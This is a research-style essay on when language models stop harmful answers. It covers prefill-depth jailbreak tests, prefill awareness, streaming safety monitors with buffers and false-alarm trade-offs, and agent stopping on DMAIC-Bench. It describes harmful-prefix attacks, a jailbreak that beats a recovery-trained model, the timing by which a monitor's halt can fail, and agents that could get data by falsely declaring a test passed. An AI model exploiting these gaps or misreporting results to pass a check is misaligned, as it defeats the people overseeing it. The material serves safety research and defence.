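The two trends are easier to compare with an inhibition function if they are written as a product:

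P(timely correction) = P(correction) × P(timely, given a correction).

The first factor is roughly how often a stop process starts, and the second is how often it then wins the race. The timely share falls as the harmful text grows, as an inhibition function would predict, because a correction that starts deeper in the answer has less room to finish. Total correction rises with the length of the harmful text in these two models.

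Whether more harm gets through depends on which changes faster: the share of answers the model corrects, or the share of those corrections that come in time. Suppose the model goes from correcting 50% of answers to correcting 60%, while the share of corrections that come in time falls from 80% to 60%. Timely corrections then fall from 40% of all answers to 36%. If the share that come in time falls only to 70%, timely corrections rise to 42% of all answers.

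The benchmark's short answers may also explain part of the rise. Answers qualified if they were even slightly longer than 80 tokens, so an 80-token prefix can be nearly the whole answer. Chat models often end answers on sensitive subjects with a caution, and a model near the end may add one whether or not the extra text has helped it recognise harm.

### How long the test waits

A score like C2-Eval's depends on how many tokens the model has in which to turn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a constant 2% chance of turning away at each token, however long the harmful prefix is. Its chance of turning within *m* tokens is

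P(turn within *m* tokens) = 1 − 0.98^*m*.

The chance that the model stops is then about 48% within 32 tokens, 64% within 50 and over 99% within 256. A researcher using a 32-token limit would report that the model stops about half the time, while one using a 256-token limit would report that the same model almost always stops.

A race would produce a different pattern from a constant chance of correction at each token. If stopping always took 40 tokens from the end of the prefix, a 32-token window would contain no corrections and a 256-token window would contain all of them. If the chance is constant, a model that has written 100 tokens without correcting itself is no closer to doing so than it was at the start.

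A constant chance of correction at each token also makes the timely share fall as the prefix gets longer. Suppose the harmful content is complete at 120 tokens and the test allows 256 new ones. After a 20-token prefix, 87% of the corrections are timely. After an 80-token prefix, only 56% are, although the model is as likely to start a correction at each token as before. If the longer prefix raised that chance to 3%, correction within 32 tokens would rise from 48% to 62%, but the timely share within 256 tokens would still fall from 87% to 70%. Llama2-Chat and Vicuna showed a similar pattern. Their falling timely share is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on late correction, but it isn't evidence that harmful text makes a model more likely to continue at each token.

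A real model's chance of turning is probably not so even. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that refusals tend to appear only after the current sentence has ended. A prefix cut at a fixed number of tokens will usually end mid-sentence, and a 32-token window that opens near the start of a long sentence could close before that sentence ends.

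### Why two depth tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues report much worse results than C2-Eval. In their tests of Any-Depth Alignment, models without an added defence, including Llama 3.1, stopped refusing almost immediately as the prefix grew. Bach and colleagues also got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B 90.1% of the time after a harmful prefix. Yet its close predecessor, Llama3-Instruct 8B, corrected itself in 96% of C2-Eval's continuations. The depth tests used by Zhang and colleagues and by C2-Eval differ in several ways.

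| | C2-Eval | Any-Depth Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the harmful text | Models of the Llama family | A GPT model fine-tuned to comply |
| Length of the full harmful answers | More than 80 tokens | More than 3,500 tokens on average |
| Longest prefix | 80 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
| New tokens in which to stop | 32 | 50 |
| What counts as stopping | A correction, as judged by GPT-4o | A refusal phrase |

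The window can't explain the difference in scores, because the test with the lower scores gave models a longer one. Prefix length can't be the main reason either, because both tests include prefixes of around 25 tokens, and at that length several models in Zhang and colleagues' test already refused fewer than 10% of the requests in one benchmark.

The judges probably account for some of the gap. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" misses responses in which the model warns that something is illegal or drifts into harmless advice. GPT-4o could count both as corrections, including warnings that came too late to matter. Neither method by itself measures whether the model stopped in time.

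The harmful text seems likely to matter more, though nobody has tested it separately. The fine-tuned GPT model wrote long, detailed, highly organised guides. Even a short piece of one makes clear what should come next, whereas the shorter answers in C2-Eval could end or change direction at almost any point. The requests also come from different collections. A simple test would be to run C2-Eval's models on the GPT prefixes and score the results with both judges.

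At nearly every depth Zhang and colleagues tested with long prefixes, most of the answer was still to come, so the approaching end of the answer can't explain a fall in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, and its refusals declined to between 0% and 15% as the prefixes approached 2,500 tokens. If refusals within a 50-token window drop from 25% to 10%, the average chance of turning to refusal falls from about 0.57% to 0.21% per token. This is the best evidence that a harmful prefix can itself make a model less likely to stop. The effect is not universal, since Llama3-Instruct and Qwen2 7B had flat scores on C2-Eval, but those models faced no prefix longer than 80 tokens.

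### Where recovery becomes rare

The experiments so far average over hundreds of requests, which can hide sharp changes in individual cases. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) plotted single mathematics attempts and found a sharp drop, after which the model could seldom rescue a failed attempt.

If every attempt has such a drop but at a different place, the average over many attempts will slope down gently, much like an inhibition function. C2-Eval's curves could hide similar drops. A model might stop a particular harmful answer easily until the text reaches a certain sentence, and hardly ever after that.

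Some of the decline was bound to appear because the researchers chose attempts that had failed, so the chance of recovery has to reach zero by the end. They also held each continuation to the original limit on total length, so later cuts left less room to continue. Neither choice would obviously produce a sudden drop in the middle, so the researchers' explanation that the reasoning takes a wrong branch there is plausible.

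The model can sometimes still recover after the drop. When the researchers added a short instruction to the model's unfinished text, its success rate barely changed, and words such as "Wait" did no better than "turtle". But when they sent the same text as a new message from the user, the model recovered much more often from the same piece of reasoning. The mistake was still in the input, so the change was in how readily the model departed from it. This agrees with the effect of the turn marker on harmful answers. It is harder to reconcile with the large effect Tsui found for "Wait", although Tsui planted the errors and mostly tested models that don't reason before answering.

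Using this finding, the researchers trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed attempt before sending the new message. Average accuracy across four models and six sets of problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. How far to go back evidently matters in mathematics, but it may matter less for harmful answers, because a model can refuse after any prefix without repairing what came before.

### Whether a prefill resembles a model's own mistake

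Nearly all the evidence on depth comes from prefills. A prefill exactly reproduces the danger of somebody else writing the opening of a harmful answer. It is a good substitute for a harmful answer that the model starts by itself only if the model responds to the supplied text as it would to its own.

Xu and colleagues saw this problem in C2-Eval. Its harmful answers came from Llama models, so the test is less realistic for models that write less like Llama. The researchers suggested collecting harmful answers from each model before testing it, but kept the fixed set so that others could use the benchmark without extra work.

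Models do respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens:

entropy = −Σ P(*v*) × ln P(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. With only two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own. Among models of about 70 billion parameters the advantage was 0.1 to 0.4, while models of about 2 billion had essentially none. A base model with no chat training also read text by its trained version with about the same entropy as text by others.

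Part of the explanation is surprise. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how little probability the model had given the latest token, and this signal affects the entropy of the next prediction. A prefill on a different topic from the one the model was about to discuss also raised the entropy. A harmful prefix is presumably very surprising to a model that would have refused, so it may lead to higher entropy than the model's own harmful text would. Prefill tests would then make models look better at stopping than they are. But higher entropy only means that the probabilities are more spread out, and a refusal need not become more likely.

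*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) provides similar evidence from a different kind of stopping, in which models could leave a conversation. The models were tested on real transcripts that contained other models' answers, and they left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. When the researchers compared this with how models behaved after their own answers, they found that another model's text often made them more likely to leave, so the original rates could be up to four times too high.

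Ensign and colleagues have no good explanation for this. GPT-4's transcripts often contained the same stock refusal, which seemed to prompt other models to leave, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's varied answers had a similar effect. Imitation doesn't explain it well either, since both GPT models rarely left when tested themselves. The factor of four can't be applied to harmful prefixes, because leaving a conversation between messages is different from stopping mid-sentence. But it does show that who wrote the text can change a measured rate severalfold.

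A model might also recognise that a prefill is not its own text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, so that an objection to harm couldn't be mistaken for recognition. They kept only the questions on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted text arguing for the other option. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked afterwards, it could tell that the text was not its own.

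Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the inserted text was reasoning, it returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. But across all the models and conditions, recognising an insertion was only weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08). When the researchers inserted the start of a direct answer, Claude recognised the insertion but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted it without recognising it in 12%.

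Recognition and resistance also depended on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at recognising it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended most on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. This is fairly reassuring for tests with harmful prefixes, since it suggests that a model turns away mainly because of what the text says. Authorship could still have a subtler effect, of the kind that shows up in entropy but not in answers to a direct question.

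In more realistic settings, whether models recognized their own messages often depended on incidental details of the test. One piece of software had left hidden formatting tags in some of the messages, and removing the tags changed how often Claude Opus 4.5 said the messages were not its own. Some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Models also rarely raised the subject without being asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change.

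The most direct comparisons come from experiments in which models wrote their own harmful text, and these suggest that prefill tests overestimate how well models stop. Sel, Keshava and colleagues' retraction examples worked much better on harmful text that the researchers had inserted than on ordinary harmful requests. The recovery-trained Gemma in Zhang and colleagues' tests usually refused after a 100-token harmful prefix, but one kind of jailbreak succeeded against it almost every time. Both comparisons change more than who wrote the text. The jailbreak stays in the model's input and may keep making a refusal less likely, and the inserted passages closely resembled the training examples. Still, the results show that a model that recovers after a prefill won't necessarily recover from its own mistake.

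### Which models outsiders can still test

Researchers outside the AI companies have fewer chances to run such tests than they did in 2024. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. But Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilled answers, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for a developer tool. A prefill now produces an error on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to a *Model Migration Guide* for Claude.

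Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that programmers using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 can no longer edit the messages around a record of the model's reasoning. The rule applies to every account, and Anthropic intends it to stop rivals from training their models on Claude's output. The restriction also makes it hard for outsiders to start these models partway into a harmful answer, so the published curves describe older or open models.

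The same restriction makes a model's own mistakes more important, because if users can't write the opening of an answer, a harmful opening has to come from the model, perhaps prompted by a jailbreak. Tests with another model's text then measure a situation that can no longer occur through that company's service. They are still relevant to open models, whose users can supply any opening.

### An experiment that could settle the question

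Prefills let the researcher set how much harmful text comes before the point where stopping is measured. If models instead make their own mistakes and the researcher records when they correct them, the answers that are easiest to stop tend to end early, which can make stopping appear to get harder with depth. Suppose that half of a model's harmful answers have a 5% chance of a correction at each token and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average is 2.75% at the start. After 50 tokens, most of the answers in the first group have ended in a correction, and the average among those still going is about 0.9%. Stopping would appear to have become three times harder, although no single answer had become harder to stop.

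A better experiment would test the model on its own text, cut at chosen depths. Researchers would first collect complete harmful answers from the model. People with relevant expertise would mark where each answer becomes usable, without knowing how the model had behaved in the later tests. The researchers would then cut every answer at several depths and have the model continue many times from each cut to the end of the answer, not just for 32 or 50 tokens. They would record the token at which the model turned away in each continuation, if it did.

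The researchers would cut every answer at every depth, so the difficulty of an answer would not be confounded with the length of its prefix. The set would need some answers that become usable early and others that become usable late, so that some cuts were equally far from the harm but at different depths. This would separate the effect of prefix length from the effect of the room left to stop before the harm. To measure the effect of authorship, the researchers would repeat the test with the same content reworded by another model, and with the jailbreak removed from the request in half of the trials.

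The positions of the turns would show whether halting takes a fixed time or has a constant chance of happening at each token. A fixed time predicts a cluster of turns at the same distance after every cut, while a constant chance predicts the most turns right after the cut. Comparing cuts equally far from the harm would show whether a longer prefix raises or lowers the chance of a turn at each token. Plotting each answer separately would show whether the change is gradual or happens at a single sentence, as it seems to in mathematics.

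## What early and late interventions cost

Even with a complete curve of stopping against depth, a developer deciding when to intervene would also need to know how bad a mistaken stop is and how much harm a late one allows. An early check is based on little text, so it will stop some harmless answers that merely begin in a suspicious way. Checking later provides more evidence, but the answer may already have done harm by then.

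### How often to check

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of its checks and halts the answer at the first flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that it halts a harmless answer within *n* checks is

P(false halt) = 1 − 0.999^*n*.

The table applies this to a hypothetical answer of 1,000 tokens. The last column gives the average number of tokens the model writes after harm appears and before the next check, if harm is equally likely to appear at any token.

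| Tokens between checks | Number of checks | Harmless answers halted | Average wait for the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.0% | about 50 tokens |
| 25 | 40 | 3.9% | 12 tokens |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5% | about 5 tokens |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63.2% | none |

Because harmful answers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can halt more harmless answers than there are harmful ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, checking every 100 tokens halts about 10 harmless answers for each harmful one the model writes, and checking every token halts about 630.

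Real checks are not independent, since two checks a token apart cover almost the same text. If all the checks on an answer agreed, the false-halt rate would stay at 0.1% however often the monitor ran. Actual monitors fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. Li and colleagues' classifiers raised 3 to 11 times as many false alarms on growing fragments as on complete answers.

Requiring two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, would cut the 63% to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring checks overlap, so whatever caused an error at one token is usually still there at the next.

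How sure a monitor should be before it halts an answer depends on the stakes. Let *C* be the cost of halting a harmless answer and *A* the harm that a halt would still prevent. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above

*C* / (*C* + *A*).

If *A* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%. If harm builds up steadily and the user has already read half of it, *A* is only 4.5 times *C*, and the threshold rises to about 18%. Once the user has read all the harmful content, *A* is zero and a halt achieves nothing. A late check can therefore use more evidence, but a halt also requires more evidence by then. The exception is when the harm depends on a detail near the end, such as a quantity in a recipe, because *A* stays high until that detail appears.

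### Text written, text shown and action taken

A harmful answer passes through up to three moments: the model writes the text, a person sees it, and a person or program acts on it. The earlier inequality, *D* + *L* < *H*, compares the depth at which the halt takes effect with the depth at which the content becomes usable, as if the user saw each token at once. If the software holds back the latest *B* tokens, the condition becomes

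*D* + *L* − *B* < *H*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monitor detects harm at token 60, the halt takes effect 22 tokens later, and the content becomes usable at token 70. The model writes 82 tokens, so without a buffer the stop fails. If the software holds back the last 16 tokens, the user has seen only 66 when the halt takes effect, and the stop succeeds. A buffer of 13 tokens would have been just enough.

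In this example, holding back a token helps as much as detecting the harm a token sooner, without requiring a better detector. A 16-token buffer delays the first word by 0.8 seconds if the model writes 20 tokens a second, and by 0.16 seconds at 100 tokens a second. After that, the text appears at its normal speed. By comparison, a monitor's own computation takes milliseconds, and Zhang and colleagues' reset token added about a second to users' wait on harmful requests.

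By default, Amazon Web Services (AWS) buffers parts of a model's answer and checks them before sending them on, according to its guide *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. This adds some delay but makes the filtering more accurate. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode, which sends text without waiting for the check.

OpenAI delays answers more selectively. According to its *Safety checks*, if a user may be breaking the company's rules, it can hold back the whole answer while it runs further checks. The answer starts to appear only if it passes. Some requests about biology or cybersecurity also get an extra check, which doesn't in itself mean the user has broken a rule, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Most users therefore never wait, and a false alarm at the first stage delays the answer instead of blocking it.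 For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI can also send an error partway through an answer if a cybersecurity request looks suspicious, though the user may already have read the beginning.

### Correcting words the user has read

If the user has already seen the text, the model can only add to it. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept this limit so that smartwatches and smart glasses can respond instantly. They trained models with 8 to 30 million parameters, small enough to run on such devices. The small model writes the first few words of an answer, and the device shows them immediately. A much larger model on a remote server then continues the answer and has to deal with any mistake in the opening.

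The larger model had to correct 3.7% of the openings when the smaller model wrote four words, 8.4% when it wrote eight and 16.4% when it wrote sixteen. Each extra word added roughly one percentage point to the share of answers that needed visible repair. The researchers recommend openings of four to eight words, which cover one to two seconds of waiting at normal reading speed.

The larger model had three ways to correct a bad opening. An explicit correction begins with the word "Correction:" and states the mistake. A natural recovery moves to the right answer with a bridging sentence of at most twelve words and doesn't mention the error. A humorous recovery treats the mistake as an intentional detour. Fifteen people each ranked the three styles on ten questions. They liked natural recovery best and explicit correction least.

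The ranking measures which answer people enjoyed reading, not whether they noticed that the opening was wrong or stopped believing it. A correction that hides the mistake might do worse on both. Cheng and colleagues consider explicit correction the most suitable style when the stakes are high. The errors they studied were also ordinary, such as a doubtful fact. A clear correction can undo much of the damage of a false statement and perhaps some of the damage of an insult, but it doesn't make harmful instructions any less usable.

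### The value of waiting before giving up

Stopping partway also has a value of its own when an answer is going nowhere. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat the decision as a comparison with a fallback, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of continuing after *t* tokens is

*V*(*t*) = P(the final answer is correct | the request and the first *t* tokens).

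Their rule abandons the answer as soon as *V*(*t*) falls below *r*, the value of the fallback. They prove that, if *V* is known exactly, this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing. It also does at least as well as a single check at a fixed token, provided that whenever *V* falls below *r* before that token, it is still below *r* at the check.

The proviso matters because waiting can have value. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the fallback is worth 0.4, so the rule is to quit. After another 50 tokens, the answer's value will either rise to 0.9, with probability 0.25, or fall to 0.1, with probability 0.75. Waiting and then taking the better option yields 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525 on average, which is more than the 0.4 from quitting at once. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting".

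The same reasoning applies to a possibly harmful answer, but the risk of waiting depends on who can see the text. While the software holds the text back, generating 50 more tokens uses only time and computing power, and those tokens may show that a suspicious opening leads to a refusal or a textbook summary. If the user sees each word as it appears, the same tokens may expose them to the harmful content. A buffer therefore gives a slow halt time to take effect and lets a monitor postpone its decision until the evidence is better.

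To estimate *V*, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the finished answer would be right. They compared checking at every token with deciding before the answer began and with deciding at one fixed token. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 solved 16% of competition mathematics problems. When 90% of attempts were abandoned, checking at every token left a set of answers that were 64% correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided in advance and 33% for the best that decided at token 100. Checking at every token saved less computation because it abandoned attempts later. When the methods abandoned only 10% of attempts, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding in advance.

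Davidov and colleagues also tested the method on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. When the system abandoned 30% of the answers, none of the rest were toxic. The best competing method had to abandon 60% to match this. The result supports monitoring the answer rather than judging only the request, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. The measure also doesn't count harmless answers that the system abandoned needlessly, which are the main drawback of stopping early.

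### Interrupting a model that has to carry on

Some interventions redirect an answer instead of ending it, and these have greater downsides the later they come. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open reasoning models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. The interruptions were an order to answer at once, a request to hurry, and new information about the problem.

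When the models had to answer immediately, they generally did better the more reasoning they had already done. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, the final answer could be up to ten times its usual length, because the model kept reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, it often did this in code comments. Koh and colleagues found the same behavior when they inserted end-of-reasoning tokens. Cutting reasoning short may therefore save less time than it appears to.

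Asking models to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

New information caused the largest losses. For the mathematics problems, the researchers changed a condition and supplied the correct one partway through, so a model that ignored the update would get the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and late updates generally reduced it more than early ones. Most of the new errors came from models that treated the update as doubtful and went back to the original problem, even though the instructions had told them to expect updates. The loss disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems when the researchers added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it had checked the update and that the user had sent it. This helped less with competition problems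 and programming.

Ending a harmful answer late should be much easier than having the model rewrite it, especially if the rewritten answer must be correct, because a refusal doesn't require repairing the answer. Restarting doesn't obviously take less reasoning than repair, though. With the added sentence, models usually needed less reasoning in total than restarting would have required, and in programming tasks one model never used more than 110% of its original amount.

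### Permission to stop

An instruction can also make a model more likely to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects work the model should continue. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality-control projects. An agent, a language model that can request data and run analyses, works through several stages, and the result of each stage determines whether the next is valid. In one task, inspectors on an electronics line accept or reject circuit boards by eye. If their judgements often disagree with the agreed answers, the factory's reject counts are unreliable, and the agent should say so and stop.

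Of the 300 decisions in the tasks, the evidence supports continuing in 248 and stopping or taking another route in 52. Each of the 52 has a counterpart at the same point in the same project where different data make continuing correct, so an agent that always stops does as badly as one that never stops.

Thirteen models, tested without special instructions, made the right choice in 92% of the matched cases where they should have continued and 19% of those where they should have stopped. They often had the evidence they needed to stop, and in 174 of the errors the model recorded the result that ruled out an analysis before it recorded the analysis. In the circuit-board task, all 13 correctly calculated that the inspectors were unreliable, then analysed the reject counts anyway.

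Running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent rejects the result in its report. Quality-control experts reviewed 32 such errors without knowing the scores. In 17, the agent relied on the invalid result in its report. In the other 15, it left the result out or used an alternative the experts accepted. Nearly half of these failures to stop at the computing stage therefore did no damage to the report, which is another reason to specify when a stop has to succeed.

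The researchers then added a paragraph saying that a justified stop counts as finishing the task and that invalid work earns nothing. The table shows the effect on four of the models, across all 300 decisions.

| Model | Correct stopping, before and after | Correct continuing, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 21% → 42% | 79% → 77% |
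| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

GPT-6 Astra got about 29 more decisions right where it should have stopped and 37 more wrong where it should have continued. In percentages, its gain looks much larger than its loss because the benchmark contains nearly five times as many decisions to continue as decisions to stop. The change is an improvement only if a wrong continuation is at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrong stop, which is easily true of dangerous instructions but may not be true of routine data analysis. In ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than one in six, the same percentages would produce far more wrong stops for each right one.

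Claude Fable 5.1 improved by 27 points with no measured downside, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But GPT-6 Astra, the only one of the 13 models to stop correctly more than half the time, had the largest downside.

Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered design. They tested GPT-6 Astra, which had changed most the first time, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, which had changed least. Each model did 16 pairs of tasks under five instructions, three times each, for 960 runs across both models. Permission to stop raised GPT-6 Astra's correct stopping from 21% to 70% and lowered its correct continuing from 81% to 70%. A reworded permission had almost the same effect. DeepSeek-v4-pro again barely responded, with correct stopping at 19% both times.

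In the paired tasks, GPT-6 Astra handled both members of a pair correctly in about 2 of 16 pairs without permission and 10 of 16 with it. An agent that simply stopped more often, whatever the data, would have gained on one member of each pair and lost on the other, so the permission evidently made the model's choices depend more on its own results.

Another instruction stated the rules for valid analysis without mentioning permission. With it, DeepSeek-v4-pro's correct stopping rose from 19% to 44% with almost no loss elsewhere. The trade-off was worse for GPT-6 Astra, whose correct continuing fell from 81% to 40% while its correct stopping reached only 33%. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

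### How people pay for readiness to stop

People who expect a stop signal also respond more slowly and miss more responses on ordinary trials. In *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues (2023) gave 41 students a stop-signal task in which the signal appeared on either 20% or 50% of trials, and told them which to expect. When signals were frequent, ordinary responses took 500 ms instead of 427 ms, and the students failed to respond on 2.9% of ordinary trials instead of 0.8%, but their estimated stop time fell from 235 to 224 ms. A second experiment with 46 students gave similar results.

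The slower responses account for most of the benefit. The task adjusted the stop-signal delay so that everyone stopped about half the time, and the average delay rose from 185 to 260 ms when signals were frequent. Faster stopping could explain only about 11 ms of that 75 ms increase. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* reports the same pattern in spoken and manual responses, where raising the share of stop trials from a sixth to a third slowed people by a further 91 ms and shortened their stop time by 38 ms.

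Like these students, GPT-6 Astra stopped better and continued worse. The students mostly became slower, and they even pressed the wrong key less often when they slowed down, whereas the model missed steps it should have taken. The instructions also differed, since Doekemeijer and colleagues changed how often people had to stop, while the permission changed the value of stopping and left its frequency alone. A closer comparison would tell people that a failed stop counts against them more than a missed response.

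The human results also suggest that buffering a language model's output would be a less disruptive way to prepare it for a possible stop. The buffer gives a monitor the extra time that people gain by slowing down. The user waits longer but doesn't lose answers, because the buffer doesn't change what the model writes.

### Actions that cannot be undone

When a model works as an agent, much of its output is tool calls, which are commands for other software to run a search, change a file or send a message. A command does nothing until the software runs it, so a check at the last moment can read the whole command before any harm occurs. Few checks on ordinary text can read the full output that early.

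An agent can usually ignore a file it read by mistake, and someone can restore a deleted file if there is a backup. But a sent email or a completed payment may be impossible to undo. A visible correction works for a doubtful fact, but it comes too late for a step that can't be undone.

Checking every step brings back the problem of repeated false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a harmless task, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking an action. About 18% of such tasks would be interrupted at least once. If the system checks only the 10 actions that are irreversible, that falls to about 1%. Asking a person to approve each step has a similar drawback, and someone who sees 200 requests may start to approve them without reading.

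Stopping an agent can also do damage if it has taken one action but not the second that completes it. If an agent moves records by deleting the old copies and then writing new ones, the safest time to stop it is before the first deletion. After that, letting it finish may do less harm than leaving the job half done. Text has no close equivalent, because half of a harmful answer is seldom worse than all of it.

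DMAIC-Bench includes a simple check before some steps, though nothing in the benchmark is irreversible. A program called the data steward holds the project's data, and in some tasks it releases the next batch only after the agent declares that an earlier test has passed. The steward does not verify the declaration, so an agent can get the data by declaring a result that its own calculation contradicts. A check before an irreversible action needs evidence other than the agent's own report.

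### Choosing when to intervene

Early intervention is better when a few words can do the harm, as with an insult or a leaked address, or when the request alone makes the danger clear. It is also the only safe choice if the provider has to show users each token immediately. Early on, all the harm can still be prevented, so the threshold *C* / (*C* + *A*) is at its lowest and a developer may reasonably accept more false alarms.

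It is better to decide later when a request is ambiguous and the answer will make its intent clear, provided that the text stays hidden or is not yet usable. For example, the answer to a question about a poison may turn out to be a history lesson, and a monitor that waits for a few sentences can let it through. A monitor can also wait when long instructions depend on a detail that comes late. A late intervention should normally end the answer or return to a point before the harm, because models do not reliably incorporate corrections deep into an answer.

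For most other systems, combining early and late intervention does less harm than using either alone. Suppose a fast monitor checks every token and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, but a flag only pauses the display while a slower, more accurate monitor reads the text. If the second monitor wrongly confirms 1% of those flags, and all the errors are independent, the pair wrongly halts about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The fast monitor alone would halt as many if it checked only every 100 tokens. With the pair, about 63% of harmless answers would still pause at least once, so the second monitor has to be quick enough for a buffer to hide most of the pauses.
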